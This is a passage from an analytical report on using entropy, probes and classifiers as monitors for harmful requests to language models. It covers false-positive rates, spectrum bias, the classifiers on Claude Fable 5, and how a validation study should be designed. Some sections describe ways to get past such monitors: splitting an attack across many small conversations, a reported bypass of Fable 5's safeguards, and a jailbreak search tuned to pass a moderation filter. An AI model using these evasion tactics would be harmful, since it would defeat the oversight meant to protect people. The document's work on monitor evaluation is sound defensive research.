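There is some evidence for such a minimum. AISI recorded the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. These minimums rose with the time a person would need, and a task ten times as long took roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model that AISI tested for this study finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. For now, a run of 100,000 tokens is very unlikely to be a takeover of a company's network from start to finish.

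However, AISI says the minimum may fall as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the model's median cost. An operator would have to lower the limit with each new model, and would learn the right value only after somebody had tested that model.

Reusing an attack also takes much less computation than inventing it. A model may need millions of tokens to find an unknown flaw and write a program that exploits it. After that, running the program against another company takes a single command. Only the first run would exceed the limit, though the later ones might do most of the damage.

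Attackers could also split the work across many conversations. At 10,000 tokens per conversation, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack would fit into about 7,300 conversations, each of which would look small. Splitting would add some overhead, and an operator who counted tokens for each customer might notice the total. An attacker who used several accounts, or models from several companies, would be harder to spot.

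The larger gap is advice, because AISI's minimum applies to models that carry out a whole task themselves, and AISI has tested it only for hacking and software. When a person does the rest of the work, the model's contribution can be as short as the one missing step in the CSIS example. Treating short requests as safe would let that answer through, along with phishing emails that are harmful only in bulk.

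A single well-documented case of severe harm would refute the strict claim that such harm requires complexity, if it met two conditions. The model's contribution would have to score below a complexity limit set in advance, and its answer would have to be decisive for someone who could not easily have found the information elsewhere. Without a limit set in advance, a defender of the claim could call any harmful answer complex after the fact.

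Researchers could look for such a case before a disaster happens. They could give people with different levels of skill only short, low-entropy answers from a model, and give a second group the internet alone. They would then measure whether the first group got further on a safe substitute task. For autonomous attacks, they could run each new model on a cyber range with a strict token limit. If a model took over the network within the limit, that limit would no longer be safe to use.

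An operator might settle for the weaker claim that severe harm from low-complexity requests is very rare. How rare it must be depends on traffic. If an operator clears 10 million short conversations a day and one in a billion contributes to severe harm (invented figures), it would let one through about every 100 days.

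## How often would such an alarm fire on harmless difficult work?

No known study has measured how often an entropy or reasoning-length alarm fires on harmless work sorted by difficulty. But when harmful requests are rare, almost all flagged requests are harmless, even if the alarm seldom makes mistakes. Detectors that classify requests by subject can have low false-positive rates on mathematics and exam questions, but the rates can exceed 50% on harmless requests that touch a sensitive topic.

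### A million requests

Suppose an operator receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its alarm catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 1%. The alarm would flag 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones (1% of 999,900). Its precision would be 90/10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would read about 111 harmless requests for every harmful one.

With p for the share of requests that are harmful, r for the share of those that the alarm catches, and f for the false-positive rate,

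precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The running-sum entropy detector flagged closer to 20% of harmless prompts. The table gives the results for both false-positive rates, first with 100 harmful requests per million and then with 42,000.

| Harmful requests per million | False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
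| 100 | 20% | 90 | 199,980 | 0.04% |
| 42,000 | 1% | 37,800 | 9,580 | 80% |
| 42,000 | 20% | 37,800 | 191,600 | 16% |

So the same alarm can be nearly useless on one service and quite good on another. The share of harmful requests is uncertain. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite a range of 3–10% for toxic and unsafe inputs in large logs of real conversations, and the 42,000 in the table matches the 4.2% they used in one test. But toxic inputs include insults, and requests that could contribute to severe harm are presumably much rarer. Their share probably also differs between a homework helper and a tool for security professionals.

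A flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by r/f, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. With a detection rate of 90%, that factor is 90 when the false-positive rate is 1%, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a flag at the 20% rate raises the chance of harm to about 4.5 in 10,000. For half of flagged requests to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

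The false alarms may also be concentrated on a few users. In an invented example, 5% of harmless requests are hard, and an alarm flags 20% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Its overall false-positive rate is 1%, and all 9,999 false alarms come from hard requests. If the errors are independent, a researcher who sends ten hard, harmless requests a day has an 89% chance of at least one false alarm each day.

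### Low rates from a detector that judges content

False alarm rates much lower than 20% are possible. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes HERALD, a detector trained on prompts that people have labeled harmful or harmless. For each layer of a language model, HERALD finds the direction in the model's internal state that best separates the two groups, then measures how strongly the state at the prompt's last token points in that direction. This value tends to rise steadily from layer to layer for harmful prompts, and to stay flat or waver for harmless ones. A very small classifier then judges the prompt from seven features of the resulting curve, such as how steadily it rises and where it first gets high.

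Mohammad and Bayazıt ran HERALD on seven collections of harmless prompts, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, the average false-positive rate across the seven collections was below 1.5%.

| Harmless prompts | Share flagged, lowest and highest of four models |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 2.9%, 6.1% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 2.1%, 2.9% |
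| MT-Bench (conversations) | 0%, 1.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 0.4%, 0.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.3%, 0.6% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0% |
| Codex (programming) | 0% |

HERALD flagged everyday instructions most often, and mathematics and code not at all. An alarm that responded to difficulty would probably do the reverse. HERALD also scores the prompt before the model starts to reason, so the amount of work a problem takes cannot directly affect the score.

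The results are less informative about work that is hard for the model. Most GSM8K problems, for example, are easy for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models. BIG-Bench Hard is a better test because it consists of tasks that older models did badly on. But Mohammad and Bayazıt don't report how many of these tasks their models solved, so it is unclear whether HERALD flags problems near a model's limit more often than easy ones.

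Most of these prompts are also far from any harmful topic. Only about 1% of MMLU's questions are about virology. A detector that flagged a third of the virology questions and nothing else would have a false-positive rate of about 0.4% on the whole collection, which is within HERALD's range.

HERALD did fairly well on XSTest, which contains safe questions that sound unsafe. Its F1 on Llama-3.1-8B was 93.7%, which implies about one error in sixteen prompts. When Mohammad and Bayazıt trained it on a different collection of labeled prompts, its F1 fell to 83.8%, or about one error in six. These errors include missed harmful prompts as well as false alarms. On ToxicChat, which comes from real user conversations, its F1 was only 64.9%. Its low false-positive rates on exam questions may therefore not carry over to ordinary traffic.

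When Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced HERALD's learned directions with random ones, its average F1 on Llama fell only from 86.3% to 77.2%. The learned directions may therefore not account for all of HERALD's success, and other differences between the harmful and harmless test prompts, such as their style, might explain part of it.

HERALD's false-positive rate on Llama averaged 1.2%. Even that rate would produce about 12,000 false alarms in the example with a million requests. If HERALD caught 90% of the harmful requests, only 0.7% of its alarms would be correct.

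### Harmless prompts that look harmful

False-positive rates are far higher on prompts that resemble harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard-1K is a collection of harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse. Yin and colleagues used it on Llama-3-8B to compare their attention-head detector with two other methods and the model's own refusals.

| Method | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged or refused |
|---|---|
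| Detector by Yin and colleagues | 58% |
| The model's own refusals | 67% |
| CAST | 71% |
| GradientCuff | 95% |

CAST pushes a model toward refusal when the model's internal state meets a set condition, and GradientCuff measures how a refusal score changes as the input changes. Neither uses entropy, but the entropy trends from the middle layers also did badly on harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones.

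"Hard" in the collection's name means hard for a safety system to judge, and many of the prompts may be easy to answer. False-positive rates on the collection are also higher than on normal traffic, because its prompts are ones on which safety systems tend to fail. But even a small share of such prompts can produce many of an operator's false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 58% of look-alikes and 1.2% of other harmless requests, and look-alikes make up 1% of harmless traffic (an invented share). The overall false-positive rate is then about 1.8%, and about a third of the false alarms come from look-alikes.

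### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a widely used product with an alarm that can fire on harmless work. Separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on Fable 5's output). They flag requests based on content, not entropy or reasoning length. When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

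A session can contain many requests, so the classifiers flagged a smaller share of requests than of sessions. If every session had 20 requests and the flags were independent, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests. Precision was probably still very low. If the classifiers fired in 4% of sessions and one session in 10,000 was harmful (invented figures), precision would be at most 0.25%, even if they caught every harmful session.

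Many of these false alarms were intentional. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin complicates comparisons with research on detectors. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that a classifier is not intended to block. A vaccine researcher's question about a virus may not meet that definition, because Anthropic means to block such questions. It counts as a false positive here, though, because it is harmless.

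The false-positive rate also changed within weeks. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls on June 12. Anthropic suspended the model and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. In one case the technique had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

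In biology, the change went the other way. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and did not want to delay releasing the model for other work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework should see far fewer fallbacks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

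Anthropic made this update by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and then retraining it on new examples. An operator can't exempt lab results from an entropy alarm this way. The operator can raise the threshold, but that lets through more harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

A later version, Fable 5.1, is better at hacking, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. Its safeguards still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to fire than those of the less capable Opus 5.

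### Errors that followed topic

The classifiers affected independent evaluators' tests of Fable 5. *The Batch*, a newsletter, reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in one broad index, mostly on science questions. Another evaluator, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

The flags did not simply follow difficulty. On GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 could answer the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the questions. Humanity's Last Exam is much harder, but many of its questions are in mathematics and other subjects that the classifiers don't cover. Fable 5 scored 53% on that exam and refused only 9% of the questions. An alarm driven by difficulty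 should have flagged more of the harder exam.

A small, informal test from around the model's launch found the same pattern with easier questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 5 the first 15 MMLU questions in each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, all of them harmless.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
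| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's extra safeguards.

Fifteen questions per subject is too few to tell whether the classifiers block biology more often than virology. If they blocked both at the same rate, a gap as large as 15 to 11 would still appear about one time in ten. The gap between biology and mathematics is far too large to be due to chance. The test was run before the August update, at a time when Anthropic was deliberately blocking almost all biology, so the results don't apply to the later classifier.

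In Fable 5's case, a mathematician could work almost undisturbed, but a biology teacher could not. An alarm based on entropy or reasoning length would probably bother different people. It would probably flag a long proof and ignore a high-school student's question about giraffes.

Difficult projects can still set off a topic-based alarm more often, because they tend to be long and involve more material. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a task with 100 checks would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. This may help explain why Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects,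 although many of those tasks were also on scientific subjects.

### A weak signal as a first filter

A high false-positive rate matters less if a flag only triggers another check, as in the first-stage filter that Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested. Their entropy detector scored every prompt, and Llama Guard then checked only those that scored above a threshold. The system blocked a prompt only if Llama Guard also classified it as unsafe.

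The test used 17,297 prompts, of which 724 contained machine-written attacks. The threshold with the highest F1 saved only 17–22% of the calls to Llama Guard, but several others gave the same F1 to two decimal places. The best of these saved 42% of calls with the first version of Llama Guard and 34% with the second. Windowed perplexity saved 18% and 14%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose these thresholds after seeing the results, so an operator would need its own labeled traffic to find a good one.

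The filter saved 42% of calls but still passed on the other 58%, or about 10,000 prompts. At most 724 of these were attacks, so it must have flagged at least 56% of the harmless prompts. It would be unusable as an alarm that blocked users, but it still saved a lot of work as a first filter. The test deliberately used unusually improbable harmless prompts, so the filter might save more calls on ordinary traffic.

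The accuracy result doesn't cover harmful requests in plain words, because every attack in the test had a machine-written suffix. The filter would probably keep many plainly worded harmful requests from reaching Llama Guard, which can recognize them from their meaning.

An operator could avoid this gap by using entropy only to add checks. Llama Guard would examine every request, and those with high entropy would also go to a slower and more careful reviewer. This wouldn't reduce the number of calls to Llama Guard, but it wouldn't create an easy way to bypass it either.

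Entropy measures are also no longer the only detectors that need little computation. Mohammad and Bayazıt calculate that HERALD adds about 262,000 arithmetic operations to the roughly 100 billion that the model needs to read a 100-token prompt. HERALD requires labeled examples and access to the model's internal state, but it tests for harmful content directly. The two methods could complement each other. Adding 200 harmless tokens to a jailbreak lowered HERALD's F1 from 86.3% to 81.5%, and an entropy detector might catch some of the machine-written suffixes that HERALD misses.

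### A second check or a refusal

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt on one high-end chip. Judging by its reported precision and recall, the first version caught 85% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the harmless prompts.

The table applies these rates to a million requests, 100 of them harmful. It assumes that an entropy alarm catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 20% of harmless ones, and that the two systems' errors are independent.

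| Policy | Chip time for Llama Guard | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything the entropy alarm flags | none | 90 | 199,980 |
| Check every request with Llama Guard | 153 hours | 85 | about 11,000 |
| Check only flagged requests with Llama Guard | 31 hours | about 77 | about 2,200 |

Using both systems spares about 9,000 harmless requests and 122 hours of chip time compared with Llama Guard alone, but it misses about eight more harmful requests. That trade-off worsens if the entropy alarm catches fewer than 90% of harmful requests, which is likely when many are in plain words, or if the two systems tend to make mistakes on the same strange but harmless prompts.

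For a user, half a second of delay is a minor inconvenience, while a refusal can mean losing the whole answer. In automated work, one blocked request may stop a larger task that depends on it. Fallback to another model is more disruptive than a short delay but less disruptive than a refusal. On GPQA Diamond, fallback was the difference between scores of 93% and 56%.

But fallback protects users less when their work is difficult. Opus 4.8 could answer the exam questions in the informal test, so a student lost little by getting its answer instead of Fable 5's. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed without fallback and 17.6% for tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8, although the two groups contained different tasks. An alarm based on difficulty would send users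 to the weaker model when they most need Fable 5.

Blocking can still be justified if the harm is severe enough. In the first example, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator blocks about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. At 20%, it blocks about 2,200. Anthropic accepted many false positives in biology because one successful attack could be catastrophic. The same reasoning could support an entropy alarm only if it caught dangerous requests that a content check would miss, and if stopping one of them was worth turning away thousands of people with harmless requests.

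## What evidence would show that an indicator works?

A convincing study would compare harmful and harmless requests that are equally hard, on the same topic and of similar length, and show that the indicator still tells them apart. It would also show that the indicator catches something simpler methods miss. As of late 2026, no known study of entropy or reasoning length has done this. Researchers have run some of these tests on probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), and near-perfect results often got much worse.

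### A study design

Suppose a company wants to know whether high token entropy reveals requests for help with computer crime. A study could go as follows.

1. State the claim, which here is that harmful requests produce higher entropy. Claims about the limit of a model's ability, or about dangerous capability, would need different evidence.
2. Collect requests for all four combinations of difficulty and harm.
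3. Pair each harmful request with a harmless one that matches it in difficulty, topic and length.
4. Set the threshold on separate data, and record it before scoring the test requests.
5. Run cheaper detectors on the same requests.
6. Report the detection rate, and the false-positive rate for each field and language.
7. Repeat the test with new kinds of request, other models and later versions of the same model.

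Difficulty is the hardest property to match, because when a model refuses a request, we can't tell whether it could have completed the task. The company could run the tasks in an isolated environment with the model's safeguards off, as AISI did on its hardest cyber range. If the model completes a harmful task in 30% of attempts, that task should be paired with a harmless one that the model also completes about 30% of the time.

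Hacking tasks can also be matched exactly for difficulty. Researchers could give the model the same break-in task twice, once with a statement that the network's owner has authorized it and once without. The technical work is identical, so difficulty can't explain a difference in entropy. The difference could still come from adding a sentence, so a third version should contain an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead.

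### Harmless cases that resemble harmful ones

In 1978, the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein explained why a diagnostic test can appear highly accurate in early studies and then perform poorly in clinics. Early studies often compared clearly sick patients with healthy people and left out patients whose other illnesses mimic the disease. This problem is now called spectrum bias.

Suppose a blood test is positive in 2% of healthy people and 40% of people who don't have the disease it tests for but have another illness with similar symptoms. Its false-positive rate would be 2% in a study of healthy volunteers, but 21% in a clinic where half the patients without the disease have the similar illness and the rest are healthy.

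In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) found the same problem in probes for five language models. Schwarz trained each probe on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions. The probes then separated other AdvBench requests from the safe questions in XSTest almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999.

Schwarz next tried 70 pairs of requests that shared a topic and had similar phrasing. One request in each pair asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. For example, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyze it during an authorized investigation use much of the same vocabulary. The AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86.

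The thresholds did even worse. Schwarz had set them in advance to catch about 95% of harmful requests, and on the pairs they caught 94–100%. But they flagged 69–99% of the harmless requests, including 69 of 70 with the Llama model. The false-positive rate stayed low on XSTest, a test made of safe questions that sound unsafe, so a detector can pass such a test and still block most legitimate work on a sensitive topic.

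The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83–93% of pairs, but this doesn't show how well a single threshold would work across all requests, which is what an operator needs. If the harmful and harmless requests score 3 and 2 in one pair and 8 and 7 in another, both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless request that scored 7. A study should therefore report results at a fixed threshold as well as the ranking within pairs.

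The probes' failure came at least partly from their training data. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs for three of the models, the probes could make the distinction. Mean entropy can't be retrained this way because it is a fixed formula, and an operator can change only the threshold or the direction. The pairs also have limits, since language models wrote them and Schwarz labeled them.

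In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested existing safety filters with paired prompts. They merged five collections of harmful prompts, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 in ten categories of harm. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial is paired with one about how bomb technology has developed.

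| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless partners flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged everything, including the harmless partner prompts. Without those prompts, it would have looked like one of the best filters, because it caught at least 96% of the attack prompts in most of the study's jailbreak tests.

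These pairs control for topic but not for difficulty, and the harmful version is sometimes longer. Some labels are also debatable. One "harmless" prompt asks how to access an ATM remotely, which a bank technician or a thief might want to know. Several people should check the labels in any new set, because a few wrong labels would make it impossible to measure a very low false-positive rate.

### Detectors that learn the wording

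Prompts matched by topic still differ in phrasing, and a detector can learn those differences instead of harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed this with probes that were over 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but far less accurate on other collections. One probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 99.4% to 0.4% on AdvBench, where it labeled almost every harmful request as harmless.

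A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on the original collections, and mostly above 95%. So the probes' high scores there were no evidence that they had detected anything beyond vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep the rest of the sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, most of the false alarms disappeared. For one Llama probe tested on rewritten AdvBench requests, the share flagged fell from 79% to 4%.

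The same experiment would work for entropy. Researchers would score the original request, a harmless rewrite with the same phrasing, and a harmless rewrite with new phrasing. If the score changes only when the phrasing does, it depends on the phrasing. An entropy formula doesn't learn trigger words as a probe can, but researchers often choose its threshold and direction from labeled examples, which can introduce the same error. This error may explain why the entropy trends in middle layers ranked look-alike prompts backwards.

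Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each prompt was safe, and the models answered with 96.5–100% accuracy. Asking directly is therefore a strong baseline for any internal measure. But the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so spectrum bias may affect this result too.

### Thresholds and sample sizes

An alarm can have a high AUROC and still work poorly at a low false-positive rate. Suppose 5% of harmless requests score above every harmful one, and the other 95% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95, yet an operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1% would catch no harmful requests. A study should therefore report how many harmful requests the alarm catches at a false-positive rate the operator could accept.

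Showing that a false-positive rate is very low takes many harmless cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Harmless cases with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
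| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Schwarz points out that zero false alarms on XSTest's 250 safe questions would still leave an indicator's true false-alarm rate unresolved. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.009% is low enough for half of all flags to be correct. Demonstrating that rate would take about 33,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. With 3,000 harmless cases, the upper bound on the rate is 0.1% if there are no false alarms and 0.16% if there is one.

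These numbers apply to each group the operator wants to protect. Testing ten fields in five languages at the 0.1% level would take 150,000 harmless requests.

The cases must also be independent. If researchers make 3,000 prompts from 30 templates, and every prompt from the same template gets the same result, they have only 30 independent cases. Finding no false alarms would then rule out only false-alarm rates above about 10%. Enough independent cases are harder to get for difficult work, because thousands of different hard tasks are expensive to write and run. A study with 300 hard projects could show at best that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%.

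Estimating a detection rate near 90% to within five percentage points takes fewer cases, about 140 harmful requests. A set the size of Xin and colleagues' could also be used to test clearly whether an indicator ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. With 417 of each, an uninformative indicator would have an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54 about 95% of the time.

### Value over cheaper methods

An indicator can separate harmful from harmless requests and still be useless if prompt length, topic, perplexity or an existing content classifier already provides the same information. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) shows how to test this by comparing detectors that read the internal state of 15 models with classifiers that see only the text, and with the models' own refusals.

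Every method worked on test prompts similar to the training prompts, even a classifier based on word frequencies, which had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Mishra and colleagues then tested the methods on 2,248 reworded requests. These included harmful requests in slang or with a persuasive justification, harmless instructions with a few alarming words, and both kinds inside jailbreak templates.

The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. That prevents a detector from looking better just because it flags more prompts. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

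| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 24% |
| Latent Guard, reading the end of the request | 24% |
| Linear probe, reading the end of the request | 32% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Classifier using a small sentence model | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard compares the model's internal state with its average states on harmful and harmless prompts. It beat every other method in the table when applied just before the reply, but at that point it mostly measured how inclined the model was to refuse. Some of its advantage came from refusals that the researchers' phrase-matching rule missed. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the rule counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

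Entropy measures of replies need the same comparison, because refusals tend to have low entropy. A measure that only predicts refusal can't detect the requests that the model would fulfill.

The baselines should include other detectors that need little computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested such detectors at Anthropic on requests for information about biological weapons. A linear probe on the model's internal state performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. A detector made by retraining only the model's last layer did slightly better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

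Cunningham and colleagues also used these detectors as first filters for a large classifier, which cut its computation more than tenfold with little loss in performance. They scored all methods at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. They didn't test attackers who target the detectors directly, so the results may be too optimistic. Still, a company that can compute entropy on its own model can usually run a probe too, so entropy should have to outperform the probe or improve results when combined with it. A customer who sees only token probabilities has fewer alternatives to entropy.

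The text alone can also account for much of a detector's success. Mohammad and Bayazıt compared HERALD with a linear classifier that used Llama's embedding layer, before the model has processed the prompt. The classifier averaged an F1 of 79.0 across eight collections, compared with 86.3 for HERALD and 87.8 for the best separate safety model.

To measure what entropy adds, researchers could train one detector on the baselines alone and another on the baselines plus entropy, and set both to the same false-positive rate. Suppose the second detector catches 15 harmful requests that the first missed, but misses 10 that the first caught. The net gain is five requests, but if the two detectors were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

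A regression coefficient above zero would be weaker evidence. Mishra and colleagues tried to predict each model's refusals from a detector's score, after controlling for the prompt's label and how many other models refused it. Llama Guard 3's score had a clearly positive coefficient, although the detector had no access to the model whose refusals it was predicting. Its score reflected something about the prompts that the controls had missed. Entropy could have a positive coefficient for the same reason if the study's measure of difficulty is crude.

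### New attacks, models and versions

Random train-test splits make detectors look better than they are, because prompts from one collection tend to share a format. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) instead held out one collection at a time and tested probes on it, using 13 collections and three models. They cite earlier work by Fomin in which this stricter method lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 percentage points.

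They also show that an average can hide opposite effects on different collections. They added a sentence to each prompt before reading the probe, to see whether asking the model to classify the message would help. One control sentence only told the model to read carefully. On Llama, this sentence seemed to make no difference on average, but it raised the AUROC on some collections and lowered it from about 0.83 to 0.63 on another.

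In another control, David and Fomin asked the model to label each message "A" or "B" without saying what the letters meant. On two of the three models, this improved the ranking about as much as asking whether the message was malicious, so the improvement didn't depend on what the labels meant. They therefore don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. A study of entropy needs similar controls, such as harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates as harmful ones.

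Attackers also adapt to defenses. In a small test, Xin and colleagues modified an automated jailbreak method so that it kept searching until its output also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate against the filtered system rose from 28% to 88%, and it needed an average of about 3.4 rounds per prompt instead of 2. A validation study should therefore let attackers see the entropy score and search for requests that keep it low.

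An indicator that works on one model may not work on the next. Schwarz set criteria in advance for what would count as a failure of this kind. Three of the five models' probes met all the criteria, and the other two gave mixed results. Training can also shift entropy enough to make an old threshold useless, so a study should fix the procedure for setting the threshold as well as its value. For example, the operator could set the threshold at the score that 0.1% of recent harmless requests exceed. Researchers would then use the same procedure to set a threshold for a later version of the model and check how many harmful requests that threshold still catches.

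### Evidence about a whole model

Testing whether an indicator reveals dangerous capability requires another kind of study, in which each case is a model instead of a request. Researchers would measure the indicator for each model on a fixed set of harmless tasks and compare it with the model's results on tests of the dangerous ability. For hacking, the tests could be cyber ranges, run with the model's safeguards off and a large token budget.

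Such a study would have few models to compare. With 12 models, the correlation between the indicator and the test results would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Newer models are also better at most things, so any number that has risen or fallen steadily over the years would correlate with hacking ability. The indicator would therefore have to predict the results better than general test scores, training compute or release date, ideally for models released after the researchers publish their predictions.

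The capability tests can be wrong as well. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing danger on a single scale. A model's true level is T, and r(u) is the test sensitivity, or how readily the available tests detect an ability at level u. The chance that the tests reveal at least level L in a model whose true level is higher is

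P(detected level ≥ L) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from L to T

Suppose the model's true level is 5, the threshold for concern is 4, and the sensitivity between them is 2. The tests show that the model is above the threshold 86% of the time. If there are hardly any tests for that range and the sensitivity is 0.1, they show this only 10% of the time.

Bova and colleagues assume that tests never overstate danger, so the highest level detected is a lower bound on the true level. With a constant sensitivity of 2, this estimate is about half a unit too low on average. They also simplify by using a single scale. A model can be good at hacking and poor at biology, so a real study would need separate tests for each.

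Poor capability tests would distort any attempt to validate an indicator. A test with a sensitivity of 0.1 would miss 90% of the models that have a dangerous ability. Researchers would label those models safe, and a perfect indicator that flagged them would appear to raise false alarms. An indicator that made the same mistakes as the tests would look better than it was. Researchers should therefore first check the tests on models already known to have the ability, and treat a low result as uncertain where the tests are weak.

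### How existing studies score

The table covers the main studies of entropy and surprisal as signs of harmful prompts, and then three studies of detectors that read the model's internal state. It leaves out reasoning length because the known studies compare it with difficulty or correctness, not with harm.

| Study and measure | Harmless cases resemble harmful ones in | Equal difficulty | Threshold and direction fixed in advance | Compared with | Models |
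|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues, running sum of entropy | Perplexity | No | Partly | Perplexity | 6 |
| Nikolenko and colleagues, middle-layer entropy | Topic or wording | No | No | Other entropy statistics | 3 |
| Dang and colleagues, attention entropy as an alarm | Alarming wording | No | No | Other uncertainty scores | 3 |
| Rubenbauer and colleagues, surprisal of the reply | Alarming wording | No | Partly | Llama Guard | 8 |
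| Mohammad and Bayazıt, HERALD | Alarming wording, in one collection | No | Yes | Safety models, embeddings | 4 |
| Schwarz, probes | Topic and phrasing, in pairs | No | Yes | Word-based classifiers | 5 |
| Mishra and colleagues, Latent Guard and probes | Alarming wording, jailbreak templates | No | Partly | Text classifiers, Llama Guard 3, refusals | 15 |

None of these studies matched the inputs they compared for difficulty. Mohammad and Bayazıt come closest to reporting false positives by field, because they give separate rates for exam questions, mathematics and code.

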